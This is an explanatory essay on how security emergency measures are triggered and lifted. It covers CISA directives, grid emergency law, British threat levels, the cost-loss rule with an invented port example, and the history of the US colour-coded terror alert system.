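CISA also oversees the security of federal civilian agencies' computer networks and has a separate legal instrument for each tier. It can issue a *Binding Operational Directive*, which sets a standing requirement, to protect federal systems from a known or reasonably suspected threat, vulnerability or risk. It can issue an *Emergency Directive* only in response to a threat, vulnerability or incident that poses a "substantial threat" to an agency's information security. An Emergency Directive can require any lawful action on the affected system, including switching it off.

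The two tests overlap, since most weaknesses that would justify an emergency order would also justify a standing one. In practice, the two kinds of order differ most clearly in their deadlines. In February 2026 CISA issued a standing directive on devices at the edge of agency networks, such as firewalls and routers, whose makers no longer provide security updates. Agencies had 12 to 18 months to identify and replace them, according to ThaiCERT's *CISA Orders Federal Agencies to Replace End-of-Support Edge Devices Within 18 Months* (2026).

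Later that month attackers were found exploiting flaws in Cisco software that agencies use to manage traffic between their offices. The worst flaw, rated 10 out of 10 for severity, could let an outsider take administrative control without logging in, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Issues Emergency Directive Over Exploited Cisco SD-WAN Flaws*. On Wednesday 25 February CISA issued Emergency Directive 26-03. Agencies had to send CISA an inventory of affected systems by the end of Thursday and install Cisco's updates by 5 p.m. on Friday, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Calls on Agencies to Secure Cisco SD-WAN Systems* (2026). They also had to collect forensic evidence and look for signs of a break-in, because the updates would not remove attackers who were already inside.

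Many agencies run their systems on commercial cloud services, which the directive did not bind directly. FedRAMP, the federal programme that vets those services, emailed every provider on its list that same evening. FedRAMP's *Emergency Directive 26-03 Mitigate Vulnerabilities in Cisco-SD WAN Systems* (2026) opens by stating that the emergency is real and "NOT a test". FedRAMP collected the answers centrally so that providers would not face the same questions from dozens of agencies. Two weeks later, CISA (2026) revised its hurriedly written directive, adding new actions and another reporting requirement. The TSA had likewise revised its rules on electronic devices after issuing them in a hurry.

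In December 2020, investigators discovered that hackers had inserted malicious code into updates of SolarWinds Orion, a widely used network management product. On 13 December, CISA issued an emergency directive telling agencies to disconnect or power down the affected products immediately and to report by noon the next day. It closed the directive in January 2026, along with nine others issued from 2019 to 2024 (Smith, 2026, *CISA Sunsets SolarWinds, Nine Other Emergency Directives*).

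HSToday's *CISA Retires Ten Emergency Directives* reports CISA's explanation that agencies had either completed the required actions or now had to take them under a standing directive, 22-01. That directive requires agencies to fix every flaw on a list of flaws known to be exploited by attackers, each by its own deadline. CISA can add a flaw to the list without writing a new directive. Adding a flaw thus acts as a small trigger within the baseline, and some of what used to need an emergency order is now routine.

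The law requires CISA to limit emergency directives to the shortest time possible, and five years is hard to reconcile with that. The delay probably did less harm than a similar one would in aviation, where a directive can require airlines to carry out changed passenger screening every day until it ends. Once an agency has removed a compromised product and checked its network, most of the work is over, even if the directive remains open. Still, the ten directives stayed open alongside newer ones until January 2026, though some had long ceased to be urgent, and such a long list makes it harder to tell which orders matter now.

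CISA has kept adding to the baseline since then. In June 2026 it issued a standing directive for agencies to prioritize security updates by risk, according to the law firm alert *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026). If agencies routinely fix the most dangerous flaws first, fewer flaws should require an order with a two-day deadline, though those that attackers find before the manufacturer does will still cause emergencies. One such emergency led CISA to order agencies in September 2025 to deal with attacks on another family of Cisco devices.

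### The power grid: a decision for two officials

CISA decides for itself when a cyber emergency exists, but for attacks on the electricity grid the President makes that decision. Under section 215A of the Federal Power Act, which Congress added in 2015, the Secretary of Energy may order emergency measures only after the President has identified a *grid security emergency* in writing.

The law defines the emergency as a cyberattack, an electromagnetic pulse, a geomagnetic storm (a disturbance of the Earth's magnetic field by the Sun) or a direct physical attack that significantly affects the reliability of the most important parts of the grid. Imminent danger of such an event also counts, so the President can act before the power goes out.

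After the declaration, the Secretary can order whatever measures he or she judges necessary to protect or restore the grid, without notice or a hearing. These orders can bind the companies that own and run the grid. The Secretary should consult them first if there is time, since a badly chosen order could cause a blackout. The law protects a company from penalties if obeying an order makes it break a reliability rule, and provides a way to recover the costs. Without those protections, a company might delay complying in the first hours of an attack while its lawyers argued over whether it was safe to do so.

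The law gives little detail about the measures. An order might require companies to start reserve power stations, cut off some customers so that hospitals and military bases keep their supply, or run part of the network in isolation. As in American aviation, the legal authority exists in advance, and the Secretary writes the order when an emergency occurs.

Each order expires within 15 days. The Secretary can reissue it for another 15, but only if the President states in writing that the emergency continues or that the measure is still needed. This is stricter than the TSA's sunset policy, which lets the agency renew its own directives. Needing the President's approval every 15 days gives the Secretary a reason to let a measure lapse when it is no longer useful, although a President who wanted it to continue could keep signing.

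Requiring a presidential declaration slows the federal order, because somebody must brief the President, who must then act in writing. A cyberattack can spread in minutes, so operators have to protect the grid with their own standing procedures at first. The federal order is better suited to the hours and days that follow. The Secretary of Energy also has an older power, under section 202(c) of the same Act, to order power stations to run during an electricity shortage or other emergency. This power needs no presidential declaration. In 2025 the Secretary used it to keep a Michigan coal plant open past its planned closing date, then renewed the order.

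### British government buildings: separate decisions about threat and response

In all of these American regimes, declaring the emergency is closely linked to changing what people do, even where two officials share the work. The British system for government buildings deliberately loosens that link by having intelligence analysts set the threat level and security practitioners set the response level.

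The government's 2006 guidance roughly matched a "normal" response to a low or moderate threat, a "heightened" response to a substantial or severe one, and an "exceptional" response to a critical one. Only the steps from moderate to substantial and from severe to critical therefore suggest a change in response. In November 2021, after a bomb exploded in a taxi outside a Liverpool hospital, the analysts raised the national level from substantial to severe. They lowered it again in February 2022. A government office that followed the guidance could have stayed at "heightened" throughout.

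One reason to keep the decisions apart is that the analysts know what terrorist groups are planning, but not which ministry has a weak back door or a public entrance that opens straight onto the street. The people who run the building know its weaknesses, what its security costs and how much disruption its staff can bear. Another reason is that a threat level that automatically activated measures in every government building would impose the same burden on a tax office in a quiet town as on a department in Whitehall.

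The separation also protects the analysts' judgement. If every increase in the threat level automatically put thousands of extra guards on duty, the analysts would be under pressure to consider the cost, and ministers would have a stronger motive to try to influence their assessments. Under the British arrangement, the analysts can report that an attack has become more likely without ordering anyone to act. The ISPS Code does not give governments that option because it uses a single number for both threat and response.

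Security measures follow the threat level more closely at the top of the scale, where there is less time for local judgement. After a suicide bomber killed 22 people at a concert in Manchester on 22 May 2017, the national threat level rose to critical the next day. The government then sent soldiers to guard sites such as Parliament and Downing Street, which freed armed police officers to patrol elsewhere. The level came down to severe on 27 May and the soldiers began to withdraw. It returned to critical for two days in September, after a bomb partly exploded on a London Underground train.

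Local discretion makes mistakes harder to catch. The government has published the national threat level since 2006, but sites are advised to keep their response measures out of public view. If a building's managers leave the response at "normal" after the threat has risen, perhaps because they are short of money or have misread the guidance, neither the public nor most of the people who work there can tell. Port officials can detain a ship that is at the wrong security level, but a British department that wants the same assurance about its buildings has to send its own inspectors.

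## How is a trigger set, and who decides?

The regimes described so far use four kinds of trigger for their emergency measures: a measured reading, a listed event, an analyst's judgement or an official declaration. The choice affects how fast people act, what mistakes they make and how easily politicians can interfere.

### Four kinds of trigger

With a *measured reading*, emergency measures start when a number from an instrument or data stream crosses a threshold set in advance. Radiation monitors at nuclear plants work this way. *Quantifying the effectiveness of early warning systems for natural hazards* (Sättele, Bründl and Straub, 2015) describes another example in the Illgraben, a Swiss catchment prone to sudden flows of mud and rock. Ground sensors and radar detect a flow that has already started, and the system turns on sirens and red lights without human approval. People downstream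 get 5 to 15 minutes' warning.

Automatic triggers tend to produce many false alarms. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* reports that designers usually set the threshold very low to miss as few dangers as possible. *Automated surveillance of 911 call data for detection of possible water contamination* describes a system that searched records of American emergency calls for signs of contaminated drinking water. The system raised 85 alarms in about 17 months, none of which involved contamination. Public health officials found five alarms a month too many, so the operators added another test that an alarm had to pass.

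A trigger set too high can miss real emergencies. *The Limits of Earthquake Early Warning Accuracy and Best Alerting Strategy* recommends setting the alert threshold for predicted shaking well below the level that causes damage. If the two levels were the same, missed alerts would be the most common outcome, because the predictions are inexact.

An accurate instrument can also measure the wrong thing. In *On Signals, Response, and Risk Mitigation*, Paté-Cornell, a risk analyst at Stanford University, gives an example from her own work. In 1990 she and a colleague estimated that the space shuttle's heat-resistant tiles created a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident on each flight. Their estimate took account of tiles that technicians had found poorly glued. A NASA contractor later counted only the tiles that had come off in flight. One tile had come off in 68 flights, and the contractor put the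 risk at 1 in 3,000. Then two more tiles came off, and the estimate returned to about 1 in 1,000.

A *listed event* is something on a written list that staff can recognise when it happens, such as attackers on a nuclear plant's land or a bomb threat against an aircraft. Staff can act within minutes because they have nothing to calculate. But nobody reacts to an event missing from the list, and staff must react to some listed events that turn out to be harmless, such as the tornadoes that the nuclear industry removed from its list in 2024. Political and commercial pressure mostly affects how the list is written, long before any emergency.

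An *analyst's judgement* can draw on evidence that no instrument measures. Gomm points out in *Why the terrorist threat level is still 'Severe'* that specific and reliable information about a threat is rare, so Britain's Joint Terrorism Analysis Centre usually has to infer the level from indirect evidence. MI5's *Threat level for Northern Ireland related terrorism in Northern Ireland reduced* lists attackers' capability, intent and timescale among the factors used to set the separate Northern Ireland level.

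An attack often prompts a change in the threat level. In November 2020 the centre raised the national level from substantial to severe, partly because of attacks in France and Vienna, according to a ministerial statement on Parallel Parliament (2020). The level rose to severe again in April 2026 after two Jewish men were stabbed in north London, as Heffer reported in *How the UK's terror threat levels work* (2026).

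Analysts can also misread the evidence they have. In late November 1941, American listening stations stopped picking up radio signals from Japan's aircraft carriers. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (Blum and Paté-Cornell, 2018) recounts that naval intelligence took the silence to mean the carriers were in their home ports, when they were actually sailing to Pearl Harbor.

An *official declaration* is a decision by someone with legal authority, such as the Indian shipping directorate's order of May 2025 or the American President's finding that a grid emergency exists. It can bind many organisations at once and authorise measures that no plant manager could order. It is also the trigger most open to political pressure, since the official who decides must answer for the consequences of acting or not acting.

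| Trigger | Typical speed | Typical error | Openness to political pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured reading | Seconds to minutes | False alarms; measuring the wrong thing | Low, once someone has set the line |
| Listed event | Minutes after staff recognise it | An event that nobody listed | Low in use, higher when people write the list |
| Analyst's judgement | Hours to days | Misread evidence; shared assumptions | Moderate; lower if ministers have no say |
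| Official declaration | Hours to days, depending on who must sign | Delay; acting to avoid blame | High |

Many systems combine these triggers. Above the Swiss village of Preonzo, instruments tracked a slowly moving rock face, and readings above a set threshold triggered an alert to experts instead of a siren. The experts predicted when the rock would fall, and evacuation orders covered the factories and road below. About 300,000 cubic metres came down on 15 May 2012. This worked because there were days of warning, whereas a mudflow in the Illgraben would arrive too quickly for experts to confer.

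### The cost-loss rule

Someone has to decide how much evidence is enough to set off any trigger. Weather forecasters have long used the *cost-loss rule*, which compares the cost of a precaution with the loss it would prevent. Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, explain it with Aesop's fable. Suppose six villagers each lose an hour's work, worth $10, when they run to help the boy, and a wolf would kill three sheep worth $200 each. Responding costs $60 and saves $600 if there is a wolf, so the boy should call whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 10%. If he follows this rule, up to 90% of his calls could be false alarms.

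The villagers always save the sheep if they come, but security measures stop only some attacks. The rule therefore needs one more term. An organisation should activate a measure when

p × r × L > C

where p is the chance of an attack that day, r is the share of attacks that the measure stops, L is the loss from a successful attack, and C is the cost of the measure for a day. The left side is the average loss that the measure prevents. Dividing C by r × L gives the *threshold*, the chance of attack above which the measure is worth its cost.

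Computer security uses a closely related rule to decide which alerts a human analyst should examine. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) weights a missed attack ten times as heavily as a false alarm, which gives a threshold of about 9%. This is slightly below the boy's 10% because the calculation gives no weight to the effort of responding to a real attack.

### An invented example

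The port and figures in this example are invented. A successful attack on the port would cost $1 billion. The port has two tiers of emergency measures, and the full tier includes everything in the light one.

| | Light tier | Full tier |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per day | $0.3 million | $3 million |
| Share of attacks stopped | 20% | 30% |
| Better than doing nothing if the daily chance of attack is above | 0.15% | 1% |
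| Better than the light tier if the daily chance of attack is above | n/a | 2.7% |

The light tier's threshold is $0.3 million divided by 20% of $1 billion, or 0.15%. The same calculation gives 1% for the full tier, but that figure is misleading because the port could use the light tier instead. Moving from light to full costs an extra $2.7 million a day and stops an extra 10% of attacks, so it is worthwhile only if the chance of attack is above 2.7%. At 2%, the full tier would be better than nothing but worse than the light tier.

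Before any warning arrives, the chance of an attack on an average day is 1 in 10,000, or about one attack every 27 years. This probability is called the *base rate*, or prior. Neither tier is worth running every day. Each year, the light tier would cost about $110 million and prevent an average loss of about $7 million.

The port also has an indicator, perhaps a pattern of suspicious messages. It fires before 90% of attacks, but also on 5% of quiet days. Over a million days there would be 100 attacks, and the indicator would fire before 90 of them. It would also fire on 49,995 of the 999,900 quiet days. Only 90 of the 50,085 alerts would come before an attack, so the chance of an attack after an alert is about 0.18%.

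That is 18 times the base rate, which is high enough to justify the light tier but far too low for the full one. The port would be on alert for about 18 days a year. The measures would cost it $5.5 million and prevent an average loss of $6.6 million, for an average net saving of $1.1 million.

The trigger is in the right place, even though about 555 of every 556 alerts would precede no attack. At 18 alerts a year, the port would wait an average of 30 years for an alert that did precede one, and many guards would retire without seeing it. When attacks are rare, even a good indicator fires mostly on quiet days because there are so many of them. A long run of false alarms is therefore poor evidence that the trigger is badly set.

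A second indicator, just as accurate and fully independent of the first, would help the port. If both fired, the chance of attack would be about 3.1%, and the full tier would be worth its cost. Both would fire on about one quiet day a year, and about 31 of every 32 such alerts would still be false alarms. But two reports from the same informant are not independent. Blum and Paté-Cornell treat linked sources as one source because counting them separately would make a rumour look confirmed.

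### When people stop responding

So far the example assumes that guards respond to the five-hundredth alert as well as they did to the first. Paté-Cornell (1986), in *Warning Systems in Risk Management*, dropped this assumption by combining a model of the signals, a model of how people respond given their memory of earlier alerts, and a model of the consequences. She applied this method to fire alarms in buildings, as Sättele and colleagues explain. An alarm is useful only if it detects the fire and people then leave, and frequent false alarms make people less likely to leave.

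Her method weighs this effect against lead time, the interval between the warning and the harm. A more sensitive smoke detector gives people longer to get out, but if burnt toast sets it off every week, somebody will disconnect it. The best setting therefore depends on how the occupants respond to false alarms as well as on the detector.

If weary guards in the invented port cause the light tier to stop 10% of attacks instead of 20%, the threshold doubles to 0.3%. An alert still means a 0.18% chance of attack, so each day of the light tier costs $300,000 but prevents an average loss of only about $180,000. There is some evidence of a similar effect outside security. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* found that from 1986 to 2004, tornadoes killed and injured more Americans in areas with a higher share of false warnings, other things being equal.

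Later work examined whether forecasters should respond by warning less often. Roulston and Smith assumed that people comply more when warnings are more reliable. In the simplest version of their model, the best probability threshold for warning rose to about 58% for a very cheap precaution. Britain's weather service was using 60% for its early warnings of severe weather, which is hard to justify under the ordinary cost-loss rule. *Socio-meteorology* (2021) similarly found, using a flood model, that forecasters had to limit false alarms even when these cost nothing in themselves, because they led people to ignore later warnings.

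Raising the threshold helps less when attacks are rare. Roulston and Smith's 58% comes from a version of their model in which forecasts of every probability are equally common. When they made confident forecasts rare and users very intolerant of false alarms, raising the threshold reduced the average cost by less than 5%. It would help the invented port even less, because the port's only indicator never raises the estimated chance of attack above 0.18%, so a higher threshold would mean never activating anything. The port also saves nothing when its guards ignore a warning, since it pays them whether or not they are attentive, while a villager in Roulston and Smith's model who ignores the boy gets an hour's work done.

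The port would do better to improve its indicator or choose measures that do not depend on people staying alert. A locked gate, for example, works as well on the five-hundredth alert as on the first, although it may burden the sailors behind it.

### Where the calculation breaks down

The formula counts only attacks that the measures stop. It leaves out *deterrence*, when an attacker sees the extra patrols and gives up. Measures that deter are therefore worth more than the formula suggests, but the benefit is hard to observe. *Public Warnings in Counterterrorism Operations* (Bakshi and Pinker, 2018) describes a paradox in which a warning leads a terrorist to postpone an attack, the public concludes that the warning was a false alarm, and people respond less to the next one. Some of the port's 555 false alarms may have deterred attacks, but nobody there could tell which ones.

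Attackers also adapt. *Crying about a strategic wolf* (Kolb and Conitzer, 2020) analyses an adversary who delays an attack to damage the credibility of the expert giving warnings. Such delays add to the public's fatigue, but they also make the expert less tempted to exaggerate. Richter (2025) reports a University at Buffalo study which found that announcing new security technology may help attackers work out which places have defences.

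The port's figures would change as attackers like these adapted. If a gang learned that suspicious messages set off the indicator, it would stop sending them, and the indicator would no longer catch 90% of attacks. Telling fewer people is a partial remedy. Pinker (2007), in *An Analysis of Short-Term Responses to Threats of Terrorism*, distinguishes private warnings to security forces from public warnings, and models how terrorists might respond to public ones.

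The threshold depends on the base rate, which is usually a guess, so it is less precise than it looks. If the port's true daily risk were 1 in 12,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, the chance of attack after an alert would be just under 0.15%, and the light tier would not be worth using. That is one attack every 33 years instead of every 27, and no port has records long enough to tell the two rates apart.

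Blum and Paté-Cornell ran into this problem when they applied a more elaborate version of the method to Pearl Harbor. Using documents from the time, they estimated that American analysts might reasonably have given Manila Bay an 86% chance of being the Japanese carriers' next target, and Oahu, the island where Pearl Harbor is, about 10%. They assumed that the losses from an alert would be one hundred-thousandth of those from a successful attack on Oahu, and that the fleet needed two days' notice. On those figures, the best time to issue an alert for Oahu was 2 December, five days before the attack.

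Even on 6 December, the model's estimate of the chance of an attack on Oahu within a week was only 2.5%. The alert was still worthwhile because the loss would be so large. An analyst who warned only the most likely target would have sent every warning to Manila and none to Oahu.

The case illustrates the reasoning well but is weak evidence that the method would have saved the fleet. Blum and Paté-Cornell found no record of how American commanders weighed these costs, so they chose the values themselves, knowing the outcome. They acknowledge that the calculation cannot detect errors in its starting probabilities and that it produces alerts only for attacks someone has already imagined. It also assumes that an alert does not change what the adversary does.

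*The Cry Wolf Effect in Evacuation* (2019) assigns a monetary value to deaths using published estimates of what people will pay to reduce their risk of dying, but no comparable figure exists for a lost war or for a month of locked gates for sailors who have done nothing wrong. The threshold falls towards zero as L rises, so anyone who treats a possible catastrophe as infinitely bad can use the formula to justify a permanent emergency. Paté-Cornell concludes that balancing false alarms against missed attacks requires a value judgement, which means that somebody needs the authority to make it.

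### Who should raise the level, and who should lower it?

Roulston and Smith propose that forecasters give probabilities and let users decide when to act. A forecaster who announces only "storm" or "no storm" has guessed, without saying so, how much a storm would harm the listeners and how many false alarms they will tolerate. If the forecaster gives a probability instead, a farmer and an airline can each judge these for themselves. The British split between threat levels and response levels follows the same logic, as does the framework of the airline association IATA, under which an airline adds measures when its assessed risk exceeds the level it has decided to tolerate.

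Splitting the decision between analysts and decision makers takes time because both have to act. Blum and Paté-Cornell consider an alternative in which the analyst issues the alert directly but uses the decision maker's view of the costs. This can work if somebody has agreed those costs in advance. A nuclear plant's shift manager can declare an emergency within 15 minutes because the industry and its regulator argued over the thresholds years earlier.

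For cheap measures that are easy to undo, one person close to the evidence should be able to raise the level on modest grounds. In the invented port, a needless day of the light tier costs $0.3 million, but on the day of an attack the tier has a one in five chance of preventing a $1 billion loss. The Coast Guard officer who raised the level in Boston on the day of the marathon bombing had this kind of power.

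Costly or irreversible measures should require better evidence and a more senior decision-maker. In *Warning Systems and Defense Policy*, Paté-Cornell and Neu (1985) examined an extreme case, the American response to a warning of nuclear attack, where nobody can recall a missile once it is launched. They compared policies that included waiting until missiles had landed and launching while the attack was under way, and argued that the choice depends partly on how reliable the warning system is.

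Whoever raises the level must also decide whom it covers. In an interview for Insurance Journal's *Hazard Warnings* (2016), Cova, who researches emergency warnings, notes that officials can choose the right time and action and still warn the wrong group.

Lowering the level needs a different test from raising it, partly because a reading that hovers around a single threshold would switch the measures on and off repeatedly. Engineers call alarms that do this "chattering alarms". *Employing Eye Trackers to Reduce Nuisance Alarms* lists remedies that include time delays and "dead-bands", which are gaps between the value that starts an alarm and the value that ends it. The invented port might activate the light tier at 0.15% and keep it until the estimate had stayed below 0.1% for three days.

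A few quiet days are weak evidence that a threat has passed, because an attacker may be waiting. Before lowering the level, officials should look for signs that the original cause has gone, such as the police arresting the plotters, the airport repairing its fence, or the aircraft carrier leaving. When nobody knows the cause, officials have to rely on time and a fresh assessment.

The power to lower the level is harder to assign because an official who lowers it the day before an attack may lose their job, while one who leaves it up a month longer than necessary will probably face only complaints about the cost. Britain gives the decision to analysts whom ministers cannot overrule. Patel (2021), then Home Secretary, told Parliament that the analysis centre keeps the level under constant review and formally reassesses it every six months. She was announcing a reduction, three months after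 the rise that followed the attacks in France and Vienna.

Analysts who are independent of ministers can still be too cautious because they fear being wrong. According to ProtectUK, the national threat level has not fallen below "substantial" since before 2006. An attack may have been likely for all that time, but outsiders cannot see the intelligence and so cannot rule out excessive caution.

Another approach is to require approval to continue the measures rather than to start them. A duty officer could activate the light tier without approval for three days, after which it would end unless a more senior official, who would also have to pay for it, agreed to extend it. The officer could then act quickly without committing the port to an open-ended expense, and nobody would have to sign an order declaring the danger over.

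## What happened when the United States gave the public a threat scale?

The triggers described so far mostly reach people who have a plan and a duty to follow it, such as a ship's crew or the shift manager of a nuclear plant. From 2002 to 2011, the American government published one national threat level for federal agencies, states, companies and the public, many of whom had neither a plan nor a duty to act.

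Tom Ridge, who ran the White House's Office of Homeland Security, announced the Homeland Security Advisory System on 12 March 2002. In the six months since the attacks of 11 September, officials had issued a series of vague warnings, and people could not tell whether each was more serious than the last. Gordon Johndroe, a former official in Ridge's office, told Grossman for *The Problem of Warning* (2015), a history of the system, that "there was no baseline for people to understand what we were saying".

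### Five colours

The presidential directive that created the system suggested measures for federal agencies to take at each threat level. NOAA, the federal weather and oceans agency, passed them on to its staff in its *Security Advisory*.

| Level | Risk of attack | Examples of suggested measures |
|---|---|---|
| Green (low) | Low | Train staff; practise prepared measures |
| Blue (guarded) | General | Check emergency communications; update response procedures |
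| Yellow (elevated) | Significant | Watch critical sites more closely; coordinate plans with neighbouring areas |
| Orange (high) | High | Take extra precautions at public events; limit threatened sites to essential staff |
| Red (severe) | Severe | Close government and public buildings; redirect or restrict transport |

The system bound all federal civilian agencies, whose heads had to write their own measures for each level. The directive only encouraged states, cities and companies to follow the system. The armed forces kept their separate force protection conditions.

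The Attorney General set the level until February 2003, when the President gave the job to the Secretary of Homeland Security, then Ridge. The Secretary had to consult the Homeland Security Council, made up of the President, the Vice President and the heads of the main departments and agencies, unless there was no time. Officials weighed whether the intelligence was credible, corroborated or specific, whether an attack was imminent, and how bad it would be. They acknowledged that the process was subjective, according to GAO's *Communication Protocols and Risk Communication Principles Can Assist in Refining the Advisory* (2004), an audit for Congress.

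Outsiders had little basis for judging these decisions. Shapiro and Cohen point out that a federal counterterrorism plan of January 2001 had described the kind of intelligence that would trigger each level of alert, but the new directive did not explain what made a risk "high" rather than "significant". The directive also defined risk as the probability of an attack combined with its gravity, so orange could mean a likely small attack or an unlikely catastrophic one. The American Psychological Association objected to this within weeks of the launch.

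### Sixteen changes, then none

The government raised the level eight times.

| Raised | Lowered | Who was covered | Occasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 Sept 2002 | 24 Sept 2002 | Whole country | Anniversary of the 2001 attacks |
| 7 Feb 2003 | 27 Feb 2003 | Whole country | Intelligence reports |
| 17 Mar 2003 | 16 Apr 2003 | Whole country | War with Iraq |
| 20 May 2003 | 30 May 2003 | Whole country | Intelligence reports |
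| 21 Dec 2003 | 9 Jan 2004 | Whole country | Intelligence reports before the holidays |
| 1 Aug 2004 | Nov 2004 | Financial firms in New York, northern New Jersey and Washington | Threat to particular buildings |
| 7 July 2005 | 12 Aug 2005 | Mass transit | London bombings |
| 10 Aug 2006 | 13 Aug 2006 (partly) | Commercial flights | Plot to bomb airliners from Britain |

The threat level was raised eight times and lowered eight times, and these 16 changes match Grossman's count. Zuckerman's *National Terrorism Threat Level* (2012) gives 17, probably because it includes the launch at yellow, the first entry in the Department of Homeland Security's *Chronology of Changes to the Homeland Security Advisory System*.

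The only red alert came in August 2006 and covered flights from Britain to the United States, while other commercial flights went to orange. The colour probably made little difference. TSA was already ordering airlines to restrict liquids, and the press wrote mostly about the plot and the new baggage rules. Shapiro and Cohen found 24 stories in New York's five main newspapers that week containing both "terror" and "alert", and only six of them mentioned the colours.

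Three days later the department lowered the threat level for flights from Britain to orange and left all commercial aviation there. It never changed a level again. In November 2010 its *Homeland Security Advisory System* page still showed yellow for the country and orange for airlines. Nobody had ever used the two lowest levels, blue and green, and orange had become the baseline for air passengers.

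### What the alerts told agencies, and what they cost

GAO sent questionnaires about the last three national orange alerts to 28 federal agencies and 56 states and territories, and 26 agencies and 43 states and territories replied. Sixteen of 24 agencies and 15 of 40 states and territories had learned of at least one change in the threat level from the news before the department told them.

The warnings gave recipients little they could use, though they improved during 2003. Of 42 states, 9 received information about threats to a particular region or sector with the March alert, and 22 received it with the December alert. The number that received any information about timing rose from 6 to 17. One federal agency responded by adding measures at all its sites, regardless of the risk to each. One locality took no action because it had no information about possible targets.

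*Risk Communication Principles May Assist in Refinement of the Homeland Security Advisory* (Yim, 2004), testimony by a GAO director, had already urged the department to use what experts know about other public warnings. GAO's audit recommended that alerts describe the nature, place and time of a threat and what to do about it. Officials replied that they shared such details when they had them. The Congressional Research Service's *Homeland Security Advisory System* (January 2008) still listed vague warnings and missing protective measures among the system's problems.

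Nobody knows what the orange alerts cost in total. The U.S. Conference of Mayors estimated in March 2003 that cities were spending $69.5 million a week. However, only 145 of its 1,185 member cities had answered its survey, and the Conference gave them no guidance on what to count. A director at a Washington think tank put the national cost at $1 billion a week by dividing the money Congress set aside for a wartime security operation by the number of weeks it lasted. That figure measures neither actual spending nor the cost of an ordinary alert.

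GAO's own figures are narrower and more reliable, though it warned against adding them up. Federal agencies reported extra costs ranging from about $190 a day to $3.7 million a day. For the two alerts of spring 2003, which lasted 40 days in total, local governments' claims ranged from about $2,800 in one state to $28 million in another. Most of the money went on overtime. Some agencies spent nothing extra because they moved existing staff, for example by closing an entrance and sending its guards on patrol.

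Average daily costs fell between the March and December alerts at 11 of the 15 agencies that reported both. Five of the 11 said they had strengthened their everyday security and so had less to add during an alert, so the fall does not necessarily mean that agencies had stopped taking the alerts seriously. Three others had cut the number of measures, one of them because more specific information allowed it to choose them better.

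Some agencies and states also described "code-orange alert fatigue", meaning that more than a few days at orange drained their security staff. This fatigue came from responding to alerts, which is a different problem from people ignoring them.

### Did an alert put more police on the street?

The effect of police on crime is hard to measure in most cities because places with a lot of crime tend to hire a lot of police. Klick and Tabarrok (2005), in *Using Terror Alert Levels to Estimate the Effect of Police on Crime*, got around this problem by using changes in the terror alert level, which had nothing to do with burglary in Washington. If crime fell there on high-alert days, extra policing was a plausible cause.

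A Florida State University study compared daily crime in Washington on high-alert (orange) days and other days. Crime was about seven offences a day, or 6.6%, lower on high-alert days. It fell by 15% in the police district that contains the White House and the National Mall, according to the university's *More cops on beat reduce crime on street, FSU study shows*.

The study is indirect evidence that the alerts changed what the police did, because it did not count officers. Tabarrok wrote in Marginal Revolution's *The Effect of Police on Crime* (2003) that during high alerts the police put on extra shifts and watched closed-circuit cameras on the Mall. Crime may instead have fallen because tourists stayed at home, leaving thieves fewer people to rob. Klick and Tabarrok controlled for midday passenger numbers on the city's underground and still found a fall of about six crimes a day.

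The result may not apply elsewhere, because the data covered only the first four orange alerts, in a capital that al-Qaeda had recently attacked. Police in Phoenix, Arizona, worked 12-hour shifts during the first orange alert but did nothing comparable for later ones. The study also does not show whether the patrols would have stopped a terrorist. Extra officers in one place can also mean fewer in another. One federal agency told GAO that its orange-alert duties kept it from deterring ordinary crime.

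### Public opinion and politics

Of Americans polled in March 2003, 73% could name the current threat level. In polls that year, 57% thought the system gave useful information, and only 9% had changed their daily routines because of an alert.

The 9% figure may not be a sign of failure, because it is unclear what the other 91% should have done. During the December 2003 alert, officials told people to carry on with their holiday travel, so a family that flew to see relatives was following the advice. The Partnership for Public Warning, an advocacy group, told Congress that this advice undermined the alert, because people would wonder how serious a threat could be if they did not need to change anything. In *Modifying the Color-Coded Threat Alert System*, Schneier (2009) likewise argued that an alert is ineffective if it creates dread and gives people nothing to do.

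Many people also suspected that politicians were using the alerts for political purposes. In February 2003, shortly before the war with Iraq, the administration lowered the level to yellow, partly so that it could raise it back to orange rather than to red when the war began. By August 2004, three months before an election, 40% of the public thought that increases in the level were at least partly political.

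George W. Bush's approval rating rose by an average of 3% after an increase in the threat level. This gave his administration a motive to issue alerts but does not show that the administration acted on that motive. After leaving office, Ridge said that some people had been "really aggressive" about raising the level and that his department had sometimes answered, "For that?" Shapiro and Cohen take this as tacit confirmation of political pressure, though he could also have been describing an honest disagreement about weak intelligence. The public could not tell which, because the government had published no standard for checking its decisions.

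### The argument of "Color Bind"

Shapiro and Cohen's article, "Color Bind", explains why this lack of trust mattered so much. The federal government could not order state governors or shopping centre owners to pay for extra guards, so it had to persuade them that the guards were worth the money. But the colour of the threat level was the only new information most of them received.

A rational police chief would therefore ask how much the colour should raise her estimate of the danger. Like the indicator at the invented port, an alert means less if it often comes on quiet days, so she would raise her estimate less if she suspected that some alerts were political. She would then divide the result by the number of places that the alert covered:

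chance that her site is hit = chance of an attack somewhere ÷ number of possible targets

Suppose an alert means there is a 10% chance of an attack somewhere in the country, and there are 100 equally likely targets. The chance for each target is 0.1%. If the alert covered only three buildings, the chance for each would be about 3.3%. These figures are invented, but they show why a national alert gave a small town so little reason to pay for overtime. The Department of Homeland Security's August 2004 alert was more persuasive because it named particular buildings, including the World Bank's headquarters, as the Transparency Policy Project notes.

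When an alert deters an attack, it looks like a false alarm to outsiders, so they trust the system less. No orange alert up to mid-2007 ended because the authorities had broken up a terrorist cell.

The government could respond by sharing more of its intelligence or by giving people better reasons to trust its word. Shapiro and Cohen prefer the second, because publishing details can expose informants and because people at sites left out of a specific warning may relax. Attackers can exploit these weaker defenses. The group behind the 2002 Bali bombings first considered the American embassy in Jakarta, found it well protected and chose softer targets.

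They therefore proposed that the department negotiate in advance with states and companies over the measures and the kind of intelligence that would justify each one. The colour alone would require only cheap steps, such as updating telephone lists. An alert for a given region could then add specific measures, such as escorts for certain hazardous shipments, and the costlier ones would need stronger evidence. A company that received a request for an expensive measure would know that the intelligence was serious without seeing it.

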